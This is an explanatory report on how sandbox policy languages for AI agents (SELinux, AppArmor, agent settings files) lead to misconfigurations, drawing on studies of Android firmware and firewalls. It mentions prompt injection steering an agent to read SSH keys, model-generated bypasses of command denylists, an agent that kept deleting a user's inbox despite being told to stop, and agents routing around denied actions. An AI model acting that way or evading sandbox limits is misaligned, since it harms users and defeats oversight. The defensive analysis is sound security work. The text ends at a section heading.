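# Policy language complexity and misconfiguration risk in agent sandboxes

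## Sandbox policies and the ways they go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on a computer, such as by editing files, installing packages, running tests and calling services over the network. Many agents do this by running shell commands, the instructions a person would type in a terminal, which can usually do anything that person's account can do. A sandbox sits outside the agent and limits what the agent's processes can do, and its policy is the set of written rules it enforces. Some policy languages amount to a few lines of settings, while others have a large vocabulary, and computer scientists have long suspected that the harder languages produce more mistakes.

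Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* states as a design principle that users will make errors if they have to translate their picture of what needs protecting into "a radically different specification language." They drew the principle from experience and offered no measurements. Later work did measure such errors, mostly in software other than agents.

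### Why agents run in sandboxes

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for agent code, starts from the observation that agents routinely run code no human has reviewed. On a developer's machine, that code could delete files, read an SSH key (a file that logs its holder in to other machines) or connect to a host an attacker controls. A deletion may be the model's own mistake, but an attacker can cause worse harm through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output that the model then follows. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, explains in *Beyond permission prompts* why a sandbox must limit both file and network access. A hijacked agent with no network limits could send SSH keys to an attacker, and one with no file limits could break out of the sandbox and reach the network that way.

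Instructing an agent to behave is not a substitute for a sandbox. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, after which it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only more text for the model. The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on the running process, so they hold whatever command the model chose, as Anthropic explains in the Claude Code documentation. Permission rules fall between instructions and sandboxes. The agent's own software applies these allow, ask or deny rules before an action runs. In Claude Code, they are checked against the text of the command, sometimes with a second model's judgement as well, while the sandbox restricts what the process then does.

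The policies themselves come in several forms:

- Label rules attach a label to each process and each file and list which labels may interact, as in the type enforcement of SELinux, a security module for Linux.
- Path rules list files by their location in the folder tree, as in AppArmor, another Linux module, which also has a learning mode that records what a program does and proposes rules allowing it.
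- System-call filters list the requests a program may make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, such as opening a file.
- Agent settings files hold short lists of folders, hosts and commands, which the agent's software turns into operating-system limits and permission rules.
- Plain-language rules, such as "ask before spending money", leave a language model to work out which actions each rule covers.

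SELinux and AppArmor both enforce mandatory access control (MAC), a set of system-wide rules that a program or ordinary user cannot override. *A Comparative Analysis of Linux Mandatory Access Control Policy Enforcement Mechanisms* (Brimhall, Garrard and colleagues, 2023) contrasts MAC with the older Unix scheme, in which a file's owner can open it to anyone. The older scheme does little to confine an agent that runs under its user's account, because the agent has the user's rights over every file the user owns.

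### A running example

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent is allowed to edit one project folder, run the project's tests and download libraries from one package registry, a server that hosts installable software. It is not allowed to read the developer's login keys or contact any other host.

That intent is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. They argued that fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident and leave fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up.

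The developer can write the network rule as an allowlist (permit the registry, refuse everything else) or as a denylist (refuse certain hosts, permit everything else). If the developer forgets to include the registry in an allowlist, the installation stops with an error, but if they forget to include a dangerous host in a denylist, the agent's work continues as before. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended permission over exclusion because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to refuse access, which people quickly detect, while a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to grant access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

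Denylists of shell commands have an extra weakness because there are many ways to write the same action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, highlights a test of 1,709 command denylists from GitHub. A language model proposed bypasses, and an automated pipeline ran them in a sandbox to see whether they worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the class of bypass.

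### Four outcomes

A policy for the running example can turn out in four ways.

| Outcome | In the running example | What the developer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The agent edits, tests and installs; keys and other hosts stay out of reach | Nothing |
| Over-restrictive | The registry is missing from the allowlist | Installation fails |
| Over-permissive | The policy allows reading the whole home folder, keys included | Nothing |
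| Unenforced | The rules are right, but the sandbox is off or only logs violations | Nothing |

Three of the four rows look the same to the developer. An honest agent fixing a bug has no reason to open the login keys, so its work doesn't show whether a rule blocks access to them. Only a deliberate test or an attack would reveal the difference.

A single policy can also be too tight in one place and too loose in another, as Claude Code's defaults are in the running example. According to Anthropic's documentation, the list of allowed domains starts empty, so the developer has to approve the registry before the agent can use it. But sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, until the user adds a rule against it. The sandbox is also off by default. If a component it depends on is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has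 chosen a setting that makes it exit instead. A developer could therefore write every rule correctly and still end up in the last row of the table.

The imbalance in what people notice also affects how policies change over time. Someone who hits a refusal wants it gone. In *Multiview*, Shen, Shan and Zhou write that system administrators have to restore legitimate access quickly without letting in anything else. A fix that grants too much may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) cites anecdotal evidence that administrators often grant too much to clear a denial. In the running example, the developer sees the installation fail and replaces the one registry with a wildcard that covers every host. The installation now works, and no later error will prompt anyone to narrow the rule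 again.

Users may not notice at once that an agent's sandbox policy is too restrictive. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports tests of coding agents under progressively tighter policies, modelled on common enterprise restrictions. Some agents retried a denied action, some found another route and some gave up. The problem is obvious when an agent gives up, but if it finds another route and finishes the task, the user may never learn that a rule was too tight. A log could still show the refusal.

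### Misconfigurations, defects and kernel exploits

The developer's keys can leak because of a misconfiguration or an implementation defect. In a misconfiguration, the sandbox enforces the policy correctly, but the policy or the setup does not match what its author intended. In an implementation defect, the enforcing software fails to do what the policy requires. We can learn about policy languages only from misconfigurations, but news reports of a "sandbox failure" often do not identify the cause.

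Rashidi checked four patched vulnerabilities against the US government's vulnerability database. In one, Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust prompt. This is clearly a defect, because rewording a rule would not have prevented it. The fragile denylists are harder to classify. By the definitions above, a denylist that misses other phrasings of the same action is a misconfiguration, because the filter correctly blocks exactly the text on its list. Rashidi, however, files them under "policy enforcement".

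Kernel exploits are a separate category because the kernel enforces most of these policies. Brimhall and colleagues note that no mandatory access control mechanism on any operating system prevents an attacker from exploiting a kernel vulnerability, though such a mechanism can contain the damage from a vulnerable application. Wang and Zheng assume the kernel is trustworthy and treat its flaws as out of scope.

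Research on agents has focused on enforcement. Rashidi found that the access-control and enforcement papers in the survey all assume that the policy is correct and its author trustworthy. None examines a policy that is too broad by mistake or that contradicts itself, or an author who grants more than intended because a narrower rule takes more work. Rashidi thinks such errors are plausibly at least as large a risk as enforcement failures, but this is a guess, supported mainly by the denylist result.

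### Expressive is not the same as obscure

People tend to call a policy language "complex" in two senses. They may mean that it is expressive, which is a matter of how many distinctions it lets a policy's author draw, or that it is obscure, which is a matter of how hard it is to tell from a policy's text what the policy will allow. An expressive language gives its author more chances to write obscure policies, but a language can have either property without the other.

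Brimhall and colleagues wrote equivalent policies for SELinux and for BPF, a Linux facility that lets administrators load small programs into the kernel. One policy had to block setuid programs, which run with the rights of the file's owner rather than those of the person who starts them. This was much easier in BPF, which is more expressive than SELinux and can enforce almost any rule that someone can write as code. SELinux had no direct way to do it, and the nearest substitute acted only when a user tried to run certain administrative commands. But writing BPF policies requires skill in kernel programming, so the researchers concede that SELinux policies may sometimes be easier to create and manage. They based this comparison on their own experience with a handful of policies and did not run a user study.

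Policy languages with very little expressive power can also be obscure. Claude Code's settings files accept a single dot as shorthand for a folder. In a project's settings, the dot means the project folder, but in the user's personal settings, it means the folder that holds those settings. Anthropic's documentation gives an example that blocks reading the home folder but allows reading the project. The same lines in the personal settings file leave the project blocked, so a reader can't predict the result without knowing which file the lines are in.

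Specialists also misread these policies. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for risky agent settings. At first it counted wildcard permissions for a common file-search command as permission to run anything, because that command can also start other programs. But Claude Code's documentation excludes that use from wildcard approval. A separate script the researchers had written to check the scanner contained the same misreading, and they had to withdraw 62 findings.

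### What would show that a language causes errors

The most direct way to compare policy languages is to give comparable people the same task in each language and score their policies against the stated intent. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011) came close to this with 54 participants. The study varied how the system resolved conflicts, where one rule allows an access and another denies it. Accuracy rates differed significantly in five of six tasks, by up to 78%.

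A policy's effect depends on which rule wins when two conflict. In the running example, one rule denies reading the home folder and another allows reading the project folder inside it. Under Claude Code's convention for read rules, the narrower path wins, so the agent can read its project. In a system Yan built, the most restrictive rule wins, so the same two rules would stop the agent from reading its project. An author who has the wrong convention in mind will write a wrong policy even if the text contains no mistakes.

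Counts of bad policies are much easier to collect but are weaker evidence. Kapner and colleagues examined 2,660 agent setups in public repositories and found that 165 of them (6.2%) approved broad classes of commands or tools in advance. They do not assume that these approvals were accidents, since a developer working inside a disposable virtual machine may want them. They also distinguish between whether a line exists in a file, how the agent's software interprets it, and whether an actual deployment relies on it. Their scan established the first and they used documentation for the second, but they did not measure the third. Even a perfect count would need a comparison, since 6.2% could be high or low for people writing such policies in any language.

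Causes other than the policy language can produce the same bad policies. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* reports a study in which 32 administrators worked on six real access-denied problems. Better log messages cut the number of insecure fixes from 27 to 1. The administrators had better information about each refusal, but the rules they had to write were the same. Someone who counted only the 27 insecure fixes could easily have blamed the configuration language.

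### How agents change the problem

The older studies mostly concern programs that have already been written. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with Android apps. An app usually has one purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and others can check the list against the code. An agent has no such developer or fixed code, only a request in ordinary language that can change from one minute to the next. For example, if a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in a project tracker, the right policy lets it open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing more. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the system could erase the agent's working context and derive a new policy, which is safe but discards useful work. It could instead adjust the existing policy, but the context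 may already contain text from an attacker.

The same problem arises within a single task. Wang and Zheng note that installing packages requires network access, but the tests that follow should run without it. A fixed policy for the running example has to keep the registry reachable throughout, so it is slightly over-permissive while the tests run. Wang and Zheng argue that the surrounding software should tighten the policy as the task proceeds. This would bring each step closer to least privilege, but anyone reading the policy would have to follow how its rules change during the task.

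The people who write policies have also changed. Administrators traditionally set mandatory access control rules for a whole system. Yan studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds, who supervised an agent that handled things like spending, messages and private data. Such users would probably make more errors than professionals if both groups worked in the same language, but they rarely do. The participants who set rules in Yan's study chose between "allow", "ask" and "never", and did not have to write label rules.

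## SELinux label rules and the errors found in device makers' policies

If policy languages cause errors, SELinux policies are likely to contain them. *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues, 2015) describes SELinux as the most fine-grained access-control module in the standard Linux kernel and adds that many people consider it the hardest to understand. According to *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026), even the simplified policy that individual users get by default has nearly 40,000 lines of rules.

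Researchers also have unusually many real SELinux policies to examine. Google added an adapted form of SELinux, known as SEAndroid, to Android in 2013 (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018, *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution*). Google maintains a reference policy, and each device maker adds rules for its own hardware and apps. The finished policy ships in the device's firmware, so anyone who unpacks the firmware can compare the device's policy with Google's.

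Some agent sandboxes use SELinux too. Red Hat lists it among the kernel-enforced layers of OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. But the error measurements come from phones and headsets, so they apply to agents only to the extent that the language and the work of writing rules are the same. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that an enterprise's administrators could write mandatory rules for agents, which would be much like the work of the phone makers' engineers.

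### How type enforcement decides

Besides processes and files, SELinux labels every other object a process might use, such as a folder or a network socket. The important part of a label is its type. A process's type is also known as its domain. Rules have this form:

```
allow domain type : class permissions
```

The domain identifies the process making the request, and the type identifies the object. The class is the kind of object, such as a file or a socket, and the permissions are operations such as opening or reading. SELinux refuses any access that no allow rule covers, even if the process runs with full administrator rights, so a policy is an allowlist.

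Part of a policy for the running example could look like this:

```
type agent_t;
type project_file_t;
type login_key_t;

allow agent_t project_file_t : dir  { search read write add_name };
allow agent_t project_file_t : file { create open read write };
```

When the agent opens a source file, the kernel looks up both labels, finds the last rule and permits the operation. When the agent tries to open a login key, no rule connects `agent_t` to `login_key_t`, so the kernel refuses and logs the refusal. A working policy would need many more lines to let the agent load system libraries, start a shell and use temporary files.

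A separate list, not shown in the fragment, assigns labels to files by path. If that list wrongly gives the key file the type `project_file_t`, the agent can read the key. Someone who reviews only the allow rules will miss the mistake, because every rule is what the developer intended.

Limiting the agent's network access to the package registry is harder. Reshetova and colleagues note that the policy in Fedora, a desktop version of Linux, labels network ports. But a port label doesn't distinguish between hosts, so a developer who relied on it would let the agent contact any host that answers on the same port as the registry.

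The agent's process also has to get the right label in the first place. A new program normally keeps the domain of the process that started it, unless a type transition rule changes it:

```
type_transition shell_t agent_exec_t : process agent_t;
```

When a shell in the domain `shell_t` starts a program file of type `agent_exec_t`, this rule selects `agent_t` for the new process. CentOS's *TE Rules*, part of an older SELinux guide, warns that defining a transition does not enable it, because separate allow rules must permit the change. If the developer leaves out the transition, and the shell's domain may run the program without one, the agent keeps the shell's label and can do whatever the shell can do, because the rules for `agent_t`, though correct, don't apply to it.

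Many people avoid writing such rules by running software in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. In the standard container policy that Red Hat describes, all container processes have the domain `container_t` and all container content has the type `container_file_t`. A process that escapes its container cannot write to other parts of the machine unless the files there have that type. This policy is easy to understand, but because all containers share the same two labels, type enforcement does not stop one container from attacking another. If a developer fixes an access denial by labeling the whole home folder `container_file_t`, the agent can also read the login keys stored there.

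### How one line becomes many permissions

Writing a rule for every pair of labels would take far too long, so the language has shorthand. According to the Android Open Source Project documentation, an attribute names a set of types, and a rule that uses the attribute applies to every type in the set. A macro is a reusable piece of policy text. One common macro, `rw_file_perms`, stands for eight file permissions.

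Suppose the developer puts three domains (the agent, an editor and a test runner) under the attribute `dev_tools`. Four file types (source code, test data, build output and downloaded packages) go under `work_files`. The developer then writes one rule:

```
allow dev_tools work_files : file { read write };
```

This line expands into 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 rules, each with one domain, one type, one class and one operation. *SEPAL* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls these atomic rules. If the developer used the `rw_file_perms` macro instead of the two operations, the line would expand into 96 atomic rules.

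Suppose that someone adds `login_key_t` to `work_files` on a second machine. Nobody has edited an allow rule, but the same line now expands into 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 atomic rules there, and two of the six new ones let the agent read and overwrite the login keys. Yu and colleagues call this "policy polysemy", and they found a case in phones. Google's policy reserves the audio hardware for processes with a particular attribute. On some Huawei devices, the policy writers also gave that attribute to a service for infrared hardware, so the service gained all the attribute's permissions.

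Google tries to catch such accidents with neverallow rules, which state that the policy must not grant certain accesses. In the running example, this line would make the build fail as soon as someone added the key type to `work_files`:

```
neverallow agent_t login_key_t : file *;
```

Neverallow rules are checked when the policy is compiled and, according to Chromium's *SELinux in ChromeOS*, deny nothing while the device is running. A device maker who controls the build can remove them, so Google has barred makers from modifying its set since Android 5.1, and its compatibility tests check finished devices for violations. Im and colleagues see the existence of these rules as a hint of how complex the policy is. SELinux already denies everything by default, so an extra check is useful only if policy writers might allow more than they realise.

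### Eight policies from Android 5.0

Android 5.0 required every process to run in a confined domain, which forced device makers to write complete policies for their own components. Reshetova and colleagues collected eight of these policies from devices on sale and compared them with Google's reference policy. The makers' policies were 1.1 to 3.2 times the size of the reference. The reference had 4,096 allow rules, while the policy on LG's G3 phone had 15,921.

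Device makers often relied on default types, which SELinux gives to objects without a specific label. Unrelated objects then share a label, and a process that needs one of them gets access to all of them. Google's policy had 42 rules for the default type for system data files, and the Samsung S6's had 204. Overusing default types breaks least privilege, but Reshetova and colleagues found only one policy in which it gave untrusted apps any access, which was to some unlabelled file-system objects.

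Device makers also put many of their preinstalled apps into a few shared domains. The domain for system apps had 46 rules in Google's policy and more than 900 on the LG G3, where it also included a preinstalled antivirus program. Every app in a shared domain gets all the permissions that any app in it needs. A developer would repeat this error by running the agent under the editor's label to avoid writing a new domain.

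Some rules appeared to have no effect. One gave ordinary apps permission to execute a program file belonging to the phone's secure environment, but the policy lacked the transition they would also have needed to run it. Other rules were dangerous, including one that let ordinary apps read and change security-related kernel settings. Reshetova and colleagues found these problems by manually searching types they considered important, so they have no total error count for any policy.

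### Turning refusals into rules

Reshetova and colleagues suspect that device makers produced some of these rules with audit2allow, a tool that reads SELinux's log of refusals and writes an allow rule for each. Each log entry contains the process's domain, the object's type and class, and the attempted operation, which is everything an allow rule needs. An engineer can run a new component until it fails, feed the log to the tool and have the component working within minutes.

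audit2allow cannot distinguish a legitimate access from a malicious one. In the running example, suppose a prompt injection makes the agent try to read the login keys, and SELinux blocks and logs the attempt. If the developer later runs audit2allow over the whole log to fix a failing test, its output will include a rule that lets the agent read the keys. The rule covers every object with the same type, so if the keys have only the default label for the home folder, the agent can also read all the other files with that label. A person has to read the output and remove such rules, which requires the expertise that the tool was supposed to replace.

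The evidence that device makers misused audit2allow is indirect. Reshetova and colleagues inferred it from rules that do nothing and from the high ratio of rules to types on two phones. Im and colleagues call the practice common among developers but do not count how often it happens. Yu and colleagues suggest it as a possible origin of a rule that lets all processes open a whole class of link files. But audit2allow generates rules from log entries, and each entry contains one source type and one target type, so someone would still have had to broaden the resulting rule to cover every process.

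### The SEPAL measurements

Yu and colleagues built SEPAL, a tool that searches for bad rules on a scale that manual review cannot reach. It expands a device's policy into atomic rules and removes those that also appear in Google's policy. It then uses a classifier to identify bad rules among the remaining ones, which the device maker added.

The classifier is trained on Google's policy, with allow rules as examples of acceptable access and neverallow rules as examples of forbidden access. Its inputs for each atomic rule include the labels, the class, the permission and the user account under which the process runs. It also uses the comments that Google's engineers left in the policy files, converted into numbers that represent who does what to which resource. One part of the model learns which combinations tend to occur together, and a neural network estimates whether access is acceptable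 for pairs of labels missing from the training data. If the model predicts that Google would forbid an access that the device maker allows, SEPAL flags the rule as "unregulated", which Yu and colleagues define as potentially risky or unnecessary.

SEPAL analysed 774 firmware images from 72 manufacturers. The images contained 595,236 customised rules, which expanded into about 3.5 million atomic rules. SEPAL flagged more than 12% of the atomic rules and traced them to 7,111 distinct rules in the makers' policies.

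The flagged share rose from 5.13% in Android 5 to 12.94% in Android 6, fell to 7.83% in Android 7 and rose to 10.27% in Android 8. For Android 9, the paper gives 17.76% in one place and 19.68% in another. Yu and colleagues suggest that the later rise came from a redesign in Android 8 that separated the makers' low-level code from the rest of the system and left makers to maintain their own part of the policy. But they also trained a separate model for each Android version, and Google's policy became finer-grained over the same period, so a maker's flagged share could rise even if its rules stayed the same.

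The classifier's error rate depends heavily on which rules it is judging. Its accuracy was 98.5% on atomic rules from Google's policy that were held back from the training data. Yu and colleagues checked by hand 368 atomic rules that SEPAL had flagged on one Huawei phone. They confirmed 283 (76.9%) as unnecessary and overly permissive, found that 40 (10.9%) were wrongly flagged, and lacked the documentation to decide on another 44. They did not report a similar check for any other device.

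No list of correct answers exists for makers' rules. Yu and colleagues admit that case-by-case judgements can be subjective, and SEPAL measures how far a rule departs from Google's practice. The researchers reported rules to seven companies, and the four that replied all confirmed the findings, which gives them some independent support. These companies removed some of the rules and kept others. They said it was hard to judge a single rule's effect on security and that removing one might break something. Sometimes their own developers did not know why a rule was there. This may be the study's clearest evidence of obscurity, because these people were responsible for the policies.

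Yu and colleagues could explain only some of the 7,111 flagged rules. They attributed 692 to coarse attributes that cover far more processes or objects than the rule's author probably meant, and another 308 were testing and debugging rules that should not have reached a released product. Those two groups make up about a seventh of the total. They also found 393 cases in which a maker had kept a rule after Google dropped it.

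A loose rule can expose a flaw that the policy had kept out of reach. For example, a hardware driver may have a bug, and Google's policy may let only one trusted process open that driver. If a device maker adds a rule that lets a diagnostic service open the driver, and another that lets a less protected process talk to the diagnostic service, each rule may look reasonable, but together they create a path from the less protected process to the bug. Yu and colleagues found this pattern on several devices with chips from the same manufacturer. The path is a misconfiguration, separate from the implementation defect in the driver. Ordinary Unix file permissions may still block the path, so a flagged rule does not always give an attacker a working route.

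### Newer measurements

The problem continued after Android 9. In *On the (In)Security of Non-resettable Device Identifiers in Custom Android Systems*, Dong and Xu (2025) examined 1,814 customised systems from 250 manufacturers, with versions up to Android 14. They looked for permanent identifiers, such as a phone's serial number, in system properties, which are shared values that programs can look up by name. SELinux controls which programs may read them. Dong and Xu found 8,192 properties that held such identifiers, and any installed app could read 3,477 of them (42%). Only 272 of the 8,192 were distinct, because many of the same properties appeared on different devices.

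Dong and Xu had a more objective standard than SEPAL, because Android has barred ordinary apps from reading these identifiers since version 10. They could also test their results on 32 real phones, where an app with no permissions retrieved 102 of the 130 exposed values that their analysis had predicted. The other 28 depended on particular conditions.

In 844 cases, the property had no specific label, probably because whoever added it forgot to include one, so it fell under a catch-all entry whose type every app may read. SELinux refuses any access that no rule covers, but a rule allowed this access through the default label. Forgetting an entry in an allowlist can therefore grant access unnoticed, as it can in a denylist.

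Dong and Xu blame other cases on overly complex rules. One Android 14 system had more than 50,000 lines of policy. Two of its exposed properties had a type that belonged to six attributes and was subject to dozens of rules, one of which gave untrusted apps access. A reviewer would have had to expand all six attributes to notice this. The explanation is plausible, but Dong and Xu did not check whether systems with shorter policies had fewer such cases.

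*Virtual Reality, Real Problems* (Simhadri and Farrukh, 2025) compares more than 300 firmware versions of virtual-reality headsets from two makers, Meta and Pico. Meta's Quest headsets kept Android's default rules for untrusted apps. Pico had removed some of the neverallow rules for those apps and given the apps access to several properties, including one that Android normally restricts. Headset makers do not have to pass Android's certification, which may be why Pico could remove the rules. The researchers had only eight Pico versions and could not run tests on the devices. Pico told them it was reviewing its policy to remove unnecessary changes.

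### Does a longer policy have more errors?

The length of an SELinux policy is a poor guide to how much it allows. Im and colleagues expanded each version of Google's reference policy into "boxes", the same units as SEPAL's atomic rules. One commit by a Google engineer cut the policy from about 1,000 rules to 200 but raised the number of allowed accesses from 214,000 to 2,315,000, because it placed every process in a domain that could do almost anything.

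Rules also overlap. Im and colleagues found 23 different rules that granted the same access, so deleting one of them would not have removed it. By contrast, five rules in Android 9 covered more than 110,000 accesses.

The best data on size and errors come from firewalls, which control traffic between networks. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 rule sets for one product, Check Point's FireWall-1, and looked for 12 kinds of error. Wool measured the complexity of a rule set as

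RC = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2

where the objects are named groups of network addresses and i is the number of network connections on the firewall. The number of errors was roughly ln(RC) + 1.5. By this formula, a rule set ten times as complex has about 2.3 more kinds of error. The only reasonably well-configured firewalls, with three errors or fewer, had complexity scores under 100, but two others in that range had six or more.

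*Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) repeated the work on 84 rule sets from two vendors, checking for 36 kinds of error and using a new complexity measure, FC. The number of kinds of error in a rule set again rose with complexity and was roughly 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10. This formula predicts 14 kinds of error at an FC of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. Wool concluded that complex rule sets are too hard for administrators to manage.

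The samples were not random, because they came from organisations that wanted their firewalls audited. Wool co-founded the company that sells the auditing software. He counted violations of general security guidelines without knowing what each organisation intended, so some of the errors may have been deliberate choices.

A larger problem is that the correlation would appear even if complexity did not confuse anyone. Wool counted each kind of error once per firewall, however many rules contained it. Suppose every rule has a 1% chance of containing a particular error, in a set of any size. A set of 10 rules then has about a 10% chance of containing that error, and a set of 100 rules has about a 63% chance. The longer set is more dangerous, since an attacker may need only one opening, but its author was no more likely to get any given rule wrong. Wool's data can't distinguish between complexity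 confusing authors and longer rule sets simply having more chances for error.

In SEPAL's results, the share of a maker's added rules that were flagged does not simply rise with the amount of customisation. In Android 8, the ten makers with the highest shares had made few changes. They averaged around 200 flagged atomic rules per image, against 415 across all makers, but had added fewer rules overall. Many of their flagged rules matched ones that larger makers had used in earlier Android versions. Copying from old policies would explain this better than mistakes caused by a policy's length.

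### Deadlines and customisation as rival causes

Reshetova et al. and Im et al. both point to the pressure to ship products quickly. When Google unconfined every process, it wrote in the commit message that the change would prevent access denials and that engineers would tighten the rules over time. They did so over about a year and a half. Im et al. link the decision to unconfine processes to Android's rapid growth and its competition with Apple, but they found no Google document explaining it. None of these studies compared rushed projects with unhurried ones, so deadline pressure is a plausible but untested explanation.

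The evidence that customisation leads to errors is stronger. Dong and Xu found no exposed identifiers in Google's own systems, which use the same policy language. The contrast between Quest and Pico also supports this, since both makers started from Android's rules and the problems appeared where one of them had changed the rules. A maker who customises must fit new rules into a policy that other people wrote and that changes with every Android release. Software suppliers may also add components that the maker's policy writers don't know about.

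The effects of customisation and language are hard to separate, because a clearer language might make customising safer. Dong and Xu's data allow a rough comparison, though they do not make it themselves. Besides properties, they examined Android's system settings, which also store shared values but use much simpler access control. SELinux rules do not decide who can read a setting; in recent versions, that depends mostly on a marker next to the setting's definition in the code. Ordinary apps could read 1,336 of the 3,620 settings that held identifiers, or 37%, compared with 42% of the properties under SELinux. If SELinux's expressiveness were the main cause of this exposure, the gap should be wider.

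The comparison is imperfect, because the simpler scheme is also obscure. Dong and Xu found no clear explanation in Android's official documentation and had to work from comments in the source code. About 95% of the exposed settings had no definition in the place where Android looks for the marker, so every app could read them. Two settings from one software supplier, Baidu, also appeared on so many devices that they make up a large share of the total. But in both schemes, makers exposed identifiers by forgetting to register a new item, and the default let every app read it.

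## AppArmor profiles and the comparison of three policy tools

AppArmor identifies files by their paths, which developers use every day, and its learning mode drafts most of the rules. The software company Novell promoted it as easier to use than SELinux. If obscure languages cause misconfigurations, people should make fewer mistakes with AppArmor than with SELinux. One experiment tested this by having the same people confine the same programs with AppArmor, SELinux and a research system called FBAC-LSM.

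### How a profile decides

An AppArmor policy consists of profiles, and each profile applies to a program, whoever runs it. Part of a profile for the running example could look like this:

```
profile agent /usr/local/bin/agent {
  /home/dev/project/    r,
  /home/dev/project/**  rw,
  /usr/bin/python3      ix,
  network peer=(ip=192.0.2.10 port=443),
}
```

The top line attaches the profile to the agent's program file. The next two lines let the agent list the project folder and read and write everything inside it, at any depth. The `ix` rule lets the agent start Python to run the tests and keeps Python under the agent's profile. The last rule allows connections to the package registry's address.

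A profile is an allowlist by default. When the agent opens a source file, the kernel compares the file's path with the rules, finds a match and permits the operation. No rule covers the login keys in `/home/dev/.ssh`, so the kernel refuses access to them and logs the refusal. Like the SELinux fragment, this one is incomplete. For example, it lacks a rule for creating a network connection.

A reviewer can check AppArmor's file rules without looking up any labels. But the rules match files only by path, so if someone saves a copy of a login key in the project folder, the agent can read it.

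Other parts of the language are harder to read. AppArmor has fifteen ways to let one program start another, each with its own short code. With both `pix` and `pux`, AppArmor looks for a separate profile for the new program. If it finds none, `pix` keeps the new program under the agent's profile, while `pux` lets it run without AppArmor limits. Agents do much of their work by starting other programs, so one wrong letter in these codes could matter more than an overly broad file rule.

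The network rule accepts addresses but not host names, so it stops working if the registry's address changes, and it also permits any other host that shares the address. According to the manual for AppArmor 5.0, if the profile declares a version of AppArmor's features that has no rules for single addresses, the software may replace the rule with a broader one that permits the same kind of connection to any address. The log would show no denials for the extra connections. Because the manual documents this behaviour, it is closer to a misconfiguration than to a defect, but the developer could not detect it by reading the rule.

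An AppArmor profile takes effect only when a program starts, so an agent that is already running unconfined when the developer loads the profile stays unconfined until it restarts.

### How learning mode writes a profile

When an AppArmor profile is in enforce mode, the kernel refuses and logs any access that no rule covers. In complain mode, the kernel logs those accesses but permits them. AppArmor's manual includes a warning that complain mode provides no security.

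Learning mode uses complain mode to build a profile. AppArmor's *aa-genprof*, a command-line tool, takes the developer through these steps:

1. The developer names the agent's program. The tool creates a basic profile if none exists and puts it in complain mode.
2. The tool marks the current place in the system log and asks the developer to start the agent in another window and use all its functions. The kernel logs each access that the profile does not cover.
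3. The developer tells the tool to scan the log. For each new entry, the tool proposes a change to the profile, and the developer decides whether to allow, deny or ignore the access.
4. The tool reloads the profile, still in complain mode. The developer repeats the run and the review until no new entries appear.
5. The developer chooses "Finish", and the tool switches the profile to enforce mode.

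The developer decides what to permit during the review, using a second tool, AppArmor's *aa-logprof*. The default answer for each access is "Allow" if the profile was in complain mode and "Deny" otherwise. Because the profile is in complain mode during learning, a developer who keeps accepting the default approves everything the agent did.

The developer can also widen a proposed rule by pressing a key that replaces the end of the path with a wildcard. If the agent read a file in the project's `src` folder, one press produces a rule for everything directly inside `src`, and a second produces `/home/dev/project/**`, which covers the whole project. If the file was in the project's top folder, the same two presses produce `/home/dev/**`, which covers the whole home folder, including login keys. When the developer allows the wider rule, the tool deletes any narrower rules that the new one covers,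 so the profile gets shorter as it becomes more permissive.

Choosing "Deny" adds a deny rule, and by default the kernel does not log accesses that such a rule blocks. If the developer denies something the tests need, the tests will fail later without a log entry showing why.

### Learning from a program that misbehaves

Learning mode can produce a policy that permits an attack, as SELinux's audit2allow can. If a prompt injection makes the agent read the login keys during the learning run, the tool proposes a rule for the key file, with "Allow" as the default answer. AppArmor's manual warns about this and advises against using complain mode in a hostile environment.

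If SELinux was enforcing its rules, it would at least have blocked the attempt before audit2allow generated a rule to allow it. In AppArmor's complain mode the attempt succeeds, so the attacker may have the keys before the review begins. The exposure can also be long. Novell's *Two Methods of Profiling*, from an older manual, describes a form of learning that can run for days or weeks.

A deny rule for the key folder, written before the learning run, would reduce the risk. Deny rules normally apply even in complain mode, and the kernel does not log what they block, so a blocked attempt would not become a proposed rule. According to the 5.0 manual, some kernels cannot support explicit denials. The developer also has to know in advance which files to protect, as with any denylist.

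Even when a program is honest, a reviewer may not be able to tell why it needs a permission. Morris (2007), in *Re: AppArmor FAQ*, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, recalls a profile for the Thunderbird mail program that AppArmor's chief architect had posted as an example. The profile let Thunderbird change the user account it runs as, and someone asked why a mail program would need that. The architect replied that learning mode had only recorded what Thunderbird did, and that Thunderbird's documentation would have to explain why. If the architect could not explain the rule, an ordinary developer would have little basis for accepting or rejecting it.

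### An experiment with three tools and two programs

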